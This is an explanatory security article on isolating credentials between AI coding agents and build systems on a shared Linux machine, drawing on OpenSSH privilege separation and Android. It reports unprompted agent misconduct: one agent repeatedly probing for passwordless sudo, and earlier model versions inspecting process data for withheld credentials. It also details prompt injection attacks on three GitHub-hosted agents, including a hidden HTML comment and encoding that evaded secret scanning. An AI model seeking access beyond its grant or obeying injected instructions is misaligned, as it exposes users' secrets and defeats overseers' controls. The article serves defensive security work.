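# Credential isolation for AI agents and build systems on a shared machine

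## Accounts, processes and credentials on one machine

Credential isolation means setting up a computer so that each program can use its own passwords, keys and tokens but cannot obtain those of other programs. It matters most where programs hold valuable secrets and also handle material from strangers. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands, reads web pages and bug reports that anyone could have written. A build runner, which fetches a project's code and automatically builds, tests and releases it, runs libraries from many outside authors. Developers often run both on the same machine.

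The oldest tool for keeping such programs apart is the account, a user identity known to the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices, represents each account by a number, the user ID. Every running program, or process, carries a user ID, and the processes it starts inherit that ID. "The agent" therefore means the language-model program and everything it launches, including test scripts. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the kernel treats the agent's requests the same as the developer's own. File permissions are based on users and groups, and *Your coding agent has your keys*, an essay for developers, notes that they "do not check intent."

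A credential is a secret that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, a private key or a token. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, from any machine. An attacker who reads a bearer token once can therefore use it without further access to the computer it came from.

### Where credentials sit

Most credentials on a developer's machine sit in ordinary files. Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's profile in plaintext in the .aws folder of the home directory, according to AWS's *Location of the shared config and credentials files*. Agents store their own logins in much the same way. On Linux, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code keeps its login in a file in the home directory with mode 0600, which lets the owner read and write the file but prevents other ordinary accounts from doing either, according to Anthropic's *Authentication* page. NVIDIA's *Where does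 an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) describes the same arrangement for NemoClaw, which relies on file ownership rather than encryption for protection. The security vendor Netwrix examined 14 popular AI tools and found their credentials mostly in plaintext files at predictable paths in the home directory.

Agents also make copies of credentials. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores session transcripts unencrypted. If the agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, or a command prints one, the password ends up in the transcript.

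The other common way to supply credentials is through environment variables, which are named strings that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to the processes it starts. If a developer sets a token this way in a terminal and then launches an agent from that terminal, the agent receives the token and passes it to the package manager and the test runner. However a credential is supplied, it is also in the memory of the process using it.

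Some programs hold a key so that other programs don't have to. The best known is ssh-agent, which despite its name has nothing to do with AI. It keeps the private keys for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. When a program connects to its socket, a local communication endpoint that appears as a file, ssh-agent performs the authentication and returns only the result, so the key stays inside ssh-agent.

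Rented cloud machines have one more place where software can get credentials. A cloud provider can attach a role, meaning a set of permissions, to a virtual machine. Software on the machine then fetches temporary credentials for that role from a service at a fixed local network address, which AWS calls the instance metadata service. This design is attractive because nobody has to store a key on disk.

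### What Linux checks

Linux applies a different test to each of these places, and a separate account does not help equally with all of them.

**Opening a file.** Every file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits. If the process's user ID matches the owner, the kernel uses the owner's bits. Otherwise, it uses the group's bits if the process belongs to the file's group, and the bits for everyone else if it doesn't. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* page adds that the process also needs search permission on every directory along the path. A home directory closed to other accounts therefore protects everything beneath it, including a file carelessly left readable by everyone.

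Whether home directories are private depends on the system's age and its administrator. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, made new home directories private (mode 0750) from version 21.04 and published a command for making existing ones private. The proposal for the change, *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04 onwards?*, described the old default as "more like a footgun than a feature". It considered a machine with one administrator and several worker accounts, much like one that hosts an agent and a build runner, where an attacker who took over one worker account could read the data of the others.

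**Reading another process's environment.** Linux gives each process a directory under /proc, and the environ file in that directory shows the environment the program started with. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) notes that later changes by the program do not appear there. So if a program reads a token from its environment and then deletes the variable, the token is still visible in environ.

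To read this file, a process must pass the weaker "read" form of what the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* calls an access mode check. The reader's user ID must match all three of the target's user IDs (real, effective and saved), and its group ID must match all three of the target's group IDs. A process with the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability, which administrators have, is exempt. The target must also be "dumpable", an attribute that a program can switch off to keep ordinary processes from inspecting it. Two processes run by the same account normally pass the check, but processes run by different ordinary accounts fail it because their user IDs differ.

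Reading another process's memory requires passing the stricter "attach" form of the check, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)* (2025). The user IDs must match as before, and a kernel component called Yama, where it is present, can add a further restriction. The Linux kernel's *Yama* documentation explains that without Yama, an attacker who compromises a chat program can attach to the same user's browser or SSH session and extract more credentials from memory.

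Yama has four settings. At 0 it adds no restrictions. At 1, its default, a process may attach only to its own descendants or to a process that has named it as a permitted debugger. At 2 only holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE may attach, and at 3 no process may.

None of Yama's four settings changes the "read" check. Even at setting 3, the maximum, a process can read the starting environment of other processes in the same account, although it cannot read their memory. An administrator who has chosen this setting might easily assume that the environment is protected too.

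Yama also has a gap involving user namespaces, a kernel feature that many sandboxes use to give a group of processes its own user IDs and privileges. According to the Linux man-pages, a process outside the namespace has every capability inside it, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE, if its user ID matches that of the namespace's creator. At Yama settings 1 and 2, other processes in the same account can therefore read the memory of a program that sandboxes itself this way. Processes in other accounts don't gain this access, because their user IDs don't match.

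**Listing a command line.** A program's command-line arguments appear in another file under /proc. The mount option hidepid controls access to other users' process directories, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc(5)* page, and its default of 0 lets every account enter them. The separate check on environ still applies but doesn't cover the command line, so any account can read a token that someone typed as an argument. A program can overwrite its arguments once it is running, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)* (2026) page, but the token is visible until it does. Setting hidepid to 1 closes the files to other accounts, and 2 also hides the directories.

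**Connecting to a socket.** A client needs write permission on the socket file and search permission on the directories above it, according to the Linux man-pages' *unix(7)*. Linux also offers "abstract" sockets, which have no file and ignore permissions, so a key-holding program that used one would need another way to tell its clients apart. By default, ssh-agent uses a socket file in the owner's home directory. OpenBSD's *ssh-agent(1)* states that only the current user can reach the socket, but that it is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Because ssh-agent turns off its dumpable attribute, another process in the same account cannot copy the key out of its memory, but that process can still ask it for any number of logins.

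**Fetching a cloud role's credentials.** The metadata service provides these credentials over the network, so file ownership doesn't restrict who can fetch them. Every account on the machine can do so until someone adds a firewall rule. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows how to add one that admits only a chosen user ID. By default the rule disappears when the machine restarts, so the administrator has to make it permanent.

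All of these checks are effective only against ordinary processes. The administrator account, root, bypasses file permissions and holds CAP_SYS_PTRACE. In effect, so does any account with a root-equivalent right, which is a permission that looks limited but lets its holder become administrator. Control of the Docker service is a common example, because Docker can start a container with the whole disk attached.

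### The example host

Consider a Linux virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, with Yama at its default setting and three accounts.

- **dev** belongs to a human developer. It holds an SSH key for other servers, in a file and also loaded into ssh-agent, and a cloud profile in the .aws folder.
- **agent** runs a coding agent. It holds an API key for the model provider, in an environment variable, and a token in a file that can push branches to the project's repository.
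- **build** runs the build runner. It holds a token for publishing the project's packages, in an environment variable, and uses a cloud deployment role that it fetches from the metadata service.

All three work on one repository, which is outside the home directories in a directory that a shared group can read and write. None of them is an administrator.

An attacker could target this machine through prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text might sit in a web page, a bug report, a library's documentation or the instruction file of a cloned repository. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers on agent security. They described an attacker who has no access to the agent, and can only alter what it will later retrieve, as the most constrained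 in their scheme but highly realistic.

An injected instruction can steal a credential without exploiting a kernel flaw, by getting an agent to read a file and make a network request, both of which coding agents do routinely. Many agents ask for approval before they run a command or open a file, but the approval check often runs in the same process that read the hostile text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose assistants and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. They excluded coding agents, reasoning that these run in more tightly controlled environments. That distinction is fair when the sandbox supplied by the agent's maker is on, but it doesn't apply when a developer runs the agent with the sandbox off.

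An agent may also look for access with no attacker involved. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* reports that an agent repeatedly checked whether it could use sudo, the command for acting as administrator, without a password. This is one developer's observation, with no count or control, and it doesn't show that the agent would use the access if it had it. But whether such a check succeeds depends on how the machine is set up, and on many developers' own accounts it would succeed.

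The build runner downloads third-party packages and runs their installation scripts and tests, so a malicious dependency executes with the build's user ID without the attacker having to fool a language model.

An agent and a build system on the same machine can each expose the other's credentials. A hijacked agent might take the build's publishing token and use it to send altered packages to everyone who installs them. A malicious dependency might take the agent's push token, giving the dependency's author access to the source code that outlasts the build. The blast radius of a compromised process or credential is everything an attacker can reach through it, and for how long. How long access lasts depends partly on the credential. Credentials for a cloud role expire automatically, whereas ssh-agent by default keeps a key for as long as it runs.

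### One account, then three

If the developer never creates the other two accounts, the agent and the build runner both run as dev, with their files in dev's home directory. The third column of the table shows what each program can then do with another program's credential. The last column shows the same for three accounts with private home directories and everything else at its default.

| Credential | Where it sits | All run as dev | Separate accounts |
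|---|---|---|---|
| dev's SSH key | File in home directory | Readable | Blocked |
| dev's SSH key | ssh-agent's socket | Usable, though not copyable | Blocked |
| dev's cloud profile | File in home directory | Readable | Blocked |
| agent's model API key | Environment variable | Readable | Blocked |
| agent's push token | File in home directory | Readable | Blocked |
| build's publishing token | Environment variable | Readable | Blocked |
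| Any token held only in memory | Process memory | Blocked by Yama, except for a process's own descendants | Blocked |
| Any token passed as an argument | Command line | Readable | Readable until hidepid is 1 or 2 |
| build's deployment role | Metadata service | Obtainable | Obtainable until a firewall rule limits it |
| Any secret left in the repository | Shared directory | Readable | Readable |

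With one account, any process can reach all six credentials. Yama is the only obstacle in that column that stops a read outright, but it protects little in practice, because nearly every token that passes through memory also sits in a file or an environment variable that the same process can read. A passphrase on the SSH key would protect the file but not the socket. The agent can also write to dev's files. If it alters the script that runs whenever dev opens a terminal, its commands will run in dev's next session, with access to whatever dev unlocks there.

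Using three accounts changes most of the table. A hijacked agent keeps its own two credentials, which it needs to work, but loses the direct route to the SSH key, the cloud profile and the publishing token. Separate accounts do not protect the deployment role, which is probably the most powerful credential on the machine.

The last row requires a change in what people store in the repository, because the accounts share it on purpose. Real passwords tend to collect in repositories, in old configuration files, generated logs and test data, and group access exposes these files to all three programs.

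### The case for a separate account

*Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (July 2026) makes a practical case for running an agent under its own user account. The agent starts with no access, and the developer grants it piece by piece, mostly read-only, so the agent cannot stumble on a privileged credential that the developer forgot was there. Drawing on first-hand use, the article treats the setup as safe enough to run agents with their permission prompts switched off. It lists as a side benefit that the developer's personal shell shortcuts no longer confuse the agents.

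Creating a separate account takes minutes and needs no new software, and the kernel enforces the boundary whatever the model has just read. Approval prompts, by contrast, depend on a person who may be skimming after dozens of requests that day. Server administrators once ran many background services under a single unprivileged account called "nobody", but an attacker who took over one service could then control them all, so the usual practice now is one account per service. Putting the agent and the build runner together in a second account would create the same problem, because it would protect dev but leave the two riskier programs open to each other.

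However, the author is more confident about switching off the prompts than the table justifies. A separate account does not restrict network access, so an injected instruction can still make the agent send its own push token to a stranger, and with the prompts off nobody will see the request. For this reason, *Your coding agent has your keys* recommends supplementing file protection with a kernel-enforced sandbox, a list of permitted network destinations, and short-lived credentials that reach only the command that needs them.

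On the example host, the administrator can close the gaps in the last column by setting hidepid to 2, adding a permanent firewall rule that lets only the build account reach the metadata service, and keeping secrets out of the repository. The agent account must also remain without sudo or Docker access. A hijacked agent can then read only two of the six credentials, the model API key and the push token. This limit holds only while the kernel enforces its own rules, which a flaw such as Copy Fail can prevent, and while no account runs code that another account wrote. The second condition fails in daily work, because the three accounts share a repository and run each other's code.

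## OpenSSH: what splitting a program between accounts achieved

Programs in separate accounts usually still have to communicate, and how much protection the separation gives depends heavily on how they do it. The best-documented case is OpenSSH, a free implementation of the SSH protocol. Its developers split the server in the early 2000s into a part with administrator rights and a part with almost none.

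The split applies two design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means every program and every user has only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or a break-in, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a right. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to tell where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.

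Unix accounts enforce least privilege only crudely. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003), which describes the OpenSSH design, notes that the kernel distinguishes mainly between root and everyone else. A program that needs root for one small task therefore tends to hold it for everything. The SSH server, sshd, needs root to check passwords, sign with the server's private key and set up a terminal for the user. Before the split, the same process also decrypted, decompressed and parsed whatever a stranger sent over the network, and one programming error in any of that code could give the stranger root access.

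A sandbox around the whole server would not have helped much. Its rules cannot depend on whether a user has logged in, so it has to permit everything a logged-in user may do.

### The monitor and the child

The redesigned sshd runs two processes for each connection. The monitor keeps root privileges, and the child handles the network traffic. The child gives up its privileges before it accepts any data from the client. It makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so that no files are visible to it, and switches to an otherwise unused user ID. An older OpenSSH README names that account "sshd" and the directory /var/empty.

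The two processes communicate over a private socket, and the child must send the monitor a request for anything that needs special rights. Before login, the requests come in a fixed order:

1. The child requests the numbers for a key exchange, which are in a file it cannot open.
2. It sends a hash of the exchange, and the monitor signs it with the server's private key to prove the server's identity.
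3. It sends the user name, and the monitor reports whether that user may log in.
4. It sends the password, or a public key and a signature, and the monitor reports whether the login succeeds.

The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only requests that fit that stage. It grants the first two requests once each. If the child sends a request that the monitor does not currently permit, the monitor terminates.

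The signing step was designed so that an attacker who controls the child process can obtain a signature but cannot copy the key. ssh-agent is based on the same idea.

After a successful login the child has to take on the user's identity, but on most Unix systems only root can change a process's user ID. The child therefore packs up the state of the session, including its encryption keys, packet counters and compression history, passes it to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which switches to the user's account and unpacks the state. Unpacking it in the new process keeps corrupted data from harming the monitor.

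From then on the child has only the user's rights. The monitor keeps running to sign when the two sides renew their keys and to create terminals. To create a terminal, it opens the device and hands the open file to the child, which is called file descriptor passing. A few systems still can't do this, so on them the separation ends at login and the process that serves the user keeps root. Version 10.6 disabled two forwarding features on those systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026).

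This design relies on more than separate accounts. Before login, the children handling different connections share one user ID, so if the operating system compared only user IDs, a hijacked child could attach to the process handling someone else's login. The operating system prevents this by marking any process that has given up root, after which only root may signal or inspect it. On Linux, the "dumpable" attribute provides similar protection.

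### What the split achieved

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. After the change, 32% of the server's code still ran with special rights, out of about 26,000 lines including the outside libraries for encryption and compression. Within OpenSSH's own code, the share was 25%. The monitor was 900 lines long.

If programming errors are spread evenly, two-thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra rights. This is the paper's own back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the even spread is doubtful. Code that parses or decompresses strangers' data is probably more exposed than average, which would make the estimate too low. But the privileged part includes the code that decides who may log in, where a logic error can be enough to let an attacker in.

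Splitting OpenSSH between accounts had a negligible effect on its speed. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, and an uncompressed 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds with the split and 1.989 without it. The differences were also below 1% with compression on, and all of them were within the measurement error.

The stronger evidence comes from five earlier vulnerabilities, each of which could have given an attacker root. For each one, the paper worked out what the attacker would have gained under the new design.

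| Flaw | Needs a login first? | What the attacker gets after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that processes network packets | No | The child, without special rights |
| Memory error in the zlib compression library | No | The child, without special rights |
| Error in challenge-response authentication | No | The child, without special rights |
| Off-by-one error in the channel code | Yes | Only the rights of the logged-in user |
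| Error in passing Kerberos tickets | Yes | Only the rights of the logged-in user |

This conclusion comes from reasoning about where the faulty code runs, and the paper reports no attacks against the new version. But some of the five bugs were unknown when the designers implemented the split, so they did not simply fit it to known bugs. The zlib error was in a third-party library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

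A hijacked child process can still open network connections from the server, which matters if other machines trust the server's address, and it can use up memory and processor time.

### What the design takes for granted

The scheme depends on a correct kernel. An attacker who controls the child can make any system call, and according to a footnote in the paper, the kernel does not always handle these calls securely. A bug in one OpenBSD call had let an attacker run code inside the kernel.

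The interface must also be narrow, because a hijacked child can send the monitor malformed requests to try to trigger a bug. OpenSSH has few request types and checks them strictly, but some requests carry complicated data. When a client offers a public key, for example, the child parses it and then the privileged monitor parses it again.

The developers are still tightening this part of the design. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* moved the login code into a separate program, so that it shares no memory layout with the code that handles the rest of the connection. *Release 10.4* (2026) added stricter checks on the session state that the processes pass to each other. A month later, *release 10.5* (2026) began rejecting public keys of disallowed types before parsing them.

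Finally, the monitor itself must be correct. Nothing in the design contains an error in the part that holds root.

### When the privileged part is wrong

The regreSSHion flaw was an error of this kind. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), a security company's advisory, showed that someone without an account or password could become root over the network.

By default, the server gives a client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts the process and runs clean-up code. In the faulty versions, that code wrote a log message, which could involve allocating memory on Linux systems that use the C library glibc. If the alarm arrived while the process was already allocating memory, the interruption could leave its memory in an inconsistent state that an attacker could exploit. Qualys wrote that the affected code "is not sandboxed and runs with full privileges".

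The attack also went through the interface. Qualys timed its messages so that the alarm would arrive while the privileged process was parsing a public key that the child had passed on. Hitting the right moment on a 32-bit Debian system took about 10,000 attempts, or three to four hours. Getting a root shell took six to eight hours on average, because Qualys also had to guess where glibc was in memory and was right only half the time. The tests used virtual machines on a fairly stable network. Qualys paused its work on the harder 64-bit version to report the flaw.

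OpenSSH had fixed the same error in 2006, but a reorganisation of the logging code accidentally removed the safeguard in October 2020. Qualys also exploited the original error in OpenSSH 3.4p1, the first version that Debian shipped with privilege separation on by default. The privileged third of the code therefore already contained a way to become root when Provos and colleagues published their analysis. They could not have listed it because nobody reported it until three years later.

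A closely related bug allows a rough comparison. Solar Designer (2024), in *Re: CVE-2024-6387*, reported that an auditing patch in Red Hat's version of OpenSSH had created a similar race in the unprivileged child. The immediate impact was lower because an attacker who won that race would have had only the child's reduced rights. This is the result expected from the 2003 design, but the comparison is based on analysis of the code because nobody had tried to exploit the bug.

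In November 2026 a much simpler mistake let attackers in. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (2026) describes a flaw on systems that use musl, a small C library, and check passwords without PAM, the usual Linux login framework. Accounts with no password have a placeholder in place of a password hash. When musl failed to compute a hash, it returned the same placeholder, so sshd found a match and accepted the login.

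In the 2003 design, the monitor checks passwords, so it would have wrongly accepted the password even if the child process was working correctly, and then opened a session in the user's account. According to Linuxiac's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 Released to Fix Critical Password Authentication Bypass*, OpenSSH's developers place the underlying cause outside their own code, but they added a workaround to sshd. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora use glibc and were not affected. On the official cloud images of Alpine Linux, which uses musl, the default user could become root without a password, so one wrongly accepted password was enough to give an attacker control of the whole machine.

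On the example host, an attacker who became root through sshd could read or use all six credentials, whichever account they belonged to.

### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, divided his mail server qmail among several accounts in the 1990s. He later decided that this had contributed nothing to its security. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that taking rights away from a program may reduce the damage from a security hole but almost never closes the hole. He wanted programmers to write fewer bugs and less code, and to reduce the amount of code users have to trust.

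His main example was a helper program that looked up internet addresses for the Netscape browser. Researchers had confined it so that it could not read the disk, but an attacker who exploited a bug in the lookup code could still take over the user's web connections by giving the browser false addresses. The confinement therefore did not remove the need to fix the bug.

Bernstein also criticized his own work. According to the qmail documentation, an intruder who controlled three of qmail's accounts still could not take over the system. He now considered this irrelevant, because an intruder who controlled the account that sends mail could steal and alter everyone's outgoing messages. He credited careful programming and a small amount of code for qmail's record, which in 2007 was four known bugs and no security holes.

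One reply is that the amount of damage matters. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer's commentary on the paper, agrees that the bug still needs fixing but sees a real difference between an attacker who crashes a shop's website and one who takes the customers' names, addresses and card details. Limiting damage also matters while users wait for a fix. In the November 2026 case, a security firm recorded the first attack less than nine hours after the flaw was published. The OpenSSH project has also found that different researchers independently rediscover bugs that AI tools have identified, which suggests that attackers can find them too.

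Even qmail was exploited in 2020, when researchers used an overflow that had been public since 2005 and that Bernstein had not regarded as a security hole. The overflow let them run commands as ordinary users but not as root, because qmail delivers each message under the recipient's own account.

Bernstein's argument is stronger against some splits than others. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota list the Netscape case under "ineffective privilege separation", which seems right. The confinement protected the disk but let the helper control the addresses of every site the user visited. By contrast, Bernstein recommended running an image converter under its own user ID, with one input, one output and no other access. An attacker who completely took over the converter could change only the output picture, which they could already do by supplying a different file.

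OpenSSH's child nearly meets that standard. Before login, it handles data from a single client, so a client who hijacks it gains little beyond control of their own connection. After login, it has only the rights the user already has. The Netscape helper and qmail's sending program handled data from many sources, so an attacker who controlled one message or one reply could interfere with the rest.

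### Android's account for each app

Android applied separate accounts to a whole operating system. It gives each app its own user ID at installation, so the kernel's ordinary rules keep one app out of another's private files and memory. Phone owners install software from thousands of unknown developers, so Android could not give all their programs the same access, as a desktop account does.

User IDs left several gaps, so Google added further layers of protection. Under ordinary file permissions, a file's owner decides who may read it, so a careless app could open its private data to every other app. Android also uses SELinux, a part of the kernel that enforces a central policy file owners cannot relax. Android 5.0 enforced it across the system in 2014, including on system programs running as root. Since Android 9, each app built for that version or later has its own SELinux sandbox and can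 no longer make its files readable by everyone.

All apps also share one kernel, and a kernel bug could let an app escape its account. Android 8.0 added a filter, based on the Linux feature seccomp, that blocks system calls apps do not need, which prevents apps from exploiting some kernel bugs. OpenSSH uses the same feature to restrict its child process on Linux. Before OpenSSH 10.4, sshd logged an error and continued if it could not turn on the filter, but that failure is now fatal.

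File permissions also cannot express a rule such as "may use the camera but not the contacts". To use such resources, an Android app sends a request to a system service, which checks the app's user ID and permissions before acting. The service does much the same job as OpenSSH's monitor, identifying each app by its account.

### What the example host lacks

The example host has the separate accounts but little of the rest of the design. Like OpenSSH, it depends on a correct kernel, but it is somewhat more exposed to kernel flaws than OpenSSH's child process or an Android app, because a separate account does not by itself filter system calls.

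The agent and the build runner don't meet the assumption of a narrow interface, because they exchange work through a shared repository where the agent can write any file with any content at any time. If a hijacked agent changes a test script, the build runner will run the script under the build account, with access to the publishing token and the deployment role. Complete mediation of file access doesn't prevent this, because the kernel checks only whether the agent may write the file and the build may read it, not what the file contains.

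There is also no monitor that anyone could check for correctness. The build account holds the more powerful credentials, so its role is roughly that of OpenSSH's monitor. But OpenSSH's monitor is a small program that answers a short list of requests and never runs code from the child, whereas the build runner exists to run other people's code.

Bernstein's objection applies fully to the agent. One process handles text from many authors, and any of them may influence how it uses the push token. The separate account limits which credentials the agent can reach, but it doesn't keep one author's text from affecting how the agent handles another's.

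To come closer to what OpenSSH achieved, the developer would have to define an interface between the two programs. For example, the agent could be allowed only to ask the build runner to test a particular commit, and the runner would do so in a process that cannot reach the publishing token or the deployment role. A separate step would publish packages only after dev had approved the commit.

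## GitHub's Copilot agent: secrets withheld from a child process of the same account

GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code on request, divides its work between processes much as OpenSSH does. One process holds credentials, and another runs the commands that a stranger might influence. But both ran under the same account. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack in which the command-running process read the credentials that GitHub had withheld from it.

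The agent runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build runner. When someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change), Actions can start a virtual machine and run steps that the project's maintainers have defined, using secrets they have stored for the purpose. On a public repository, strangers can normally open issues and pull requests. An AI agent can be one of the steps, in which case it shares the machine with the rest of the build. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in such a run belongs by default to one "trust domain", with tokens in environment variables and configuration files that every process can see.

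### Three agents and one kind of attack

Guan first found the problem in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on other agents. Guan's *Comment and Control* (2026) describes successful attacks on three agents. The title plays on "command and control", the server from which an attacker usually directs hijacked machines. These attacks needed no such server because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

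| Agent | Text that carried the instruction | Credentials exposed | Where they came out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | Review comment and run log | $100 bounty, one command blocked, a warning in the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue | $1,337 bounty, extra instructions to the model |
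| Copilot agent (GitHub) | Hidden comment in the body of an issue | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot API token and a one-time job code | File in a pull request | $500 bounty, "architectural limitation" |

The Claude and Gemini attacks could start without any action by the victim, because maintainers often set these agents to run on every new pull request or issue. GitHub Actions reduces the exposure by withholding secrets from pull requests that come from forks by default, but some projects override this so that their automation works on outsiders' contributions.

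Copilot starts only when somebody assigns an issue to it, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that only users with write access can trigger its work. Guan got past this check by putting the instruction in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent received with the rest of the text. The maintainer saw a harmless request and assigned it to Copilot. Microsoft's mitigations for prompt injection include a measure against hidden characters. Removing hidden text would prevent this kind of concealment, but the instructions to Claude and Gemini were visible.

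Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that the tool's documentation now tells users to run it only on pull requests they trust. This advice rules out the pull requests that most need a security review. Lyons also found that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Guan knew of users whose projects were pinned to a vulnerable version and who had no obvious way to find out that it was vulnerable.

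### What the filter removed and what it left

The attack on Copilot is the most informative of the three because GitHub had built defences against this kind of theft and Guan got past them all. GitHub filtered the environment of the agent's shell, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and restricted the agent's network access.

A parent process ran the agent and started a shell for the commands that the model chose. The parent removed sensitive variables from the shell's copy of the environment. A separate process gave the model tools for working with GitHub. This process was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The filter applied only to the shell, so the parent and the MCP server kept their full environments.

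The hidden instruction had Copilot list the running processes and their environments. The kernel allowed this because the shell had the same user ID as the processes it inspected. All four stolen credentials came from the MCP server's environment.

The filter had worked as written and kept the credentials out of the shell's own environment. This helps prevent accidental leaks, such as a test that prints its environment into a public log. But the filter controls only what the shell receives when it starts. The kernel controls what the shell can fetch afterwards, and GitHub had set up nothing, such as a separate account, that would make the kernel block access to the credentials.

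OpenSSH avoids this by running the exposed process under another user ID. GitHub could also have blocked this particular read without a second account by having the parent and the MCP server turn off their "dumpable" attribute, as ssh-agent does. That fix would be more fragile because every helper program that holds a secret, including MCP servers written by other people, would have to do the same, and each one's environment would be readable until it did. Commands in the same account might also be able to alter the files those programs load the next time they start.

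### Why the scanner and the firewall missed the leak

Before Copilot pushes its work, it sends the changes to GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known patterns such as the fixed prefixes of GitHub's tokens. The injected instruction had Copilot encode the process listing before saving it, so the prefixes no longer appeared in the file. A better scanner could decode the common encodings first, but an attacker who controls a shell can choose a less common one. Pattern matching is therefore a poor defence against someone deliberately hiding a token, though it is good at catching one that a developer commits by mistake.

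The firewall limits which internet hosts the agent's commands can contact, but it has to allow GitHub because the agent's job is to push code there. Copilot committed the encoded file and pushed it like any other change, and the attacker downloaded it from the resulting pull request. GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that the firewall always allows the hosts Copilot uses to reach GitHub, and that it covers only processes started through the agent's shell tool, not MCP servers. GitHub advises against treating the firewall as "a comprehensive security solution".

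GitHub's limits on pushing did not help either. According to Microsoft, Copilot can push only to branches set aside for it, and automated workflows do not run on its changes until a person approves them. These rules keep altered code out of the main branch, but they do not prevent a leak, because anyone can read the file on a public repository as soon as the pull request exists.

GitHub at first closed Guan's report, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the filtering code, recovered from the published program, as proof that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It described the exposure as "a known consequence of the current runtime design" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. Guan's post demonstrates the theft, which shows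 that the filter did not keep secrets from the shell. The post does not show what an attacker could have done with the four credentials, so it is unclear how far GitHub had underestimated the risk.

### Safeguards that share an account with the attacker

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists "in-agent controls" as one of four recurring failures in incidents involving agents' credentials. These safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to constrain, so text that takes over the agent can take over the safeguard too. Copilot's filter failed a little differently, because the attack reached another copy of the same secrets without disabling the filter.

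Google's response to Guan fits Ganesan's description better. Guan told SecurityWeek, in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google had added "guardrail prompts" to the model's standing instructions and left its tools unchanged. The defence, like the attack, is therefore text that the model reads. Anthropic blocked the command that lists processes. Unlike a prompt, that block can be enforced, but the same information was available by other routes. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. He recommended listing the few tools that an agent needs and allowing nothing else.

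A much larger theft shows that constraining the agent helps little when other programs share its account. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool. The malware posted what it found in repositories whose names gave the campaign its name, s1ngularity. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct credentials from an estimated 1,079 machines, treating each leak repository with at least one secret as one machine.

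The malware searched common file locations and environment variables, and also looked for installed AI coding tools and asked them to search. GitGuardian found that it had targeted such tools on 366 machines, but only 95 of them produced the results file it had requested. Many of the tools apparently refused, and some responded that the request looked like credential harvesting. GitGuardian suggests that these refusals may be a valuable, if unintentional, security control.

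That seems generous, because a missing file doesn't always mean the model refused. The tool might have been logged out or have failed for some other reason. More importantly, the malware was already running under the developer's account, so it could open the developer's files without the model's help. About half of the stolen credentials were still valid when GitGuardian checked. On August 28 the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

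An agent can also look for withheld credentials when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports that earlier versions in several cases inspected process data to obtain credentials Anthropic had deliberately withheld. It describes the final version as "greatly improved", although such tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent". A developer who relies on environment filtering therefore also relies on the model not to search process data for the credentials.

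### Changes since April, and the Black Hat attacks

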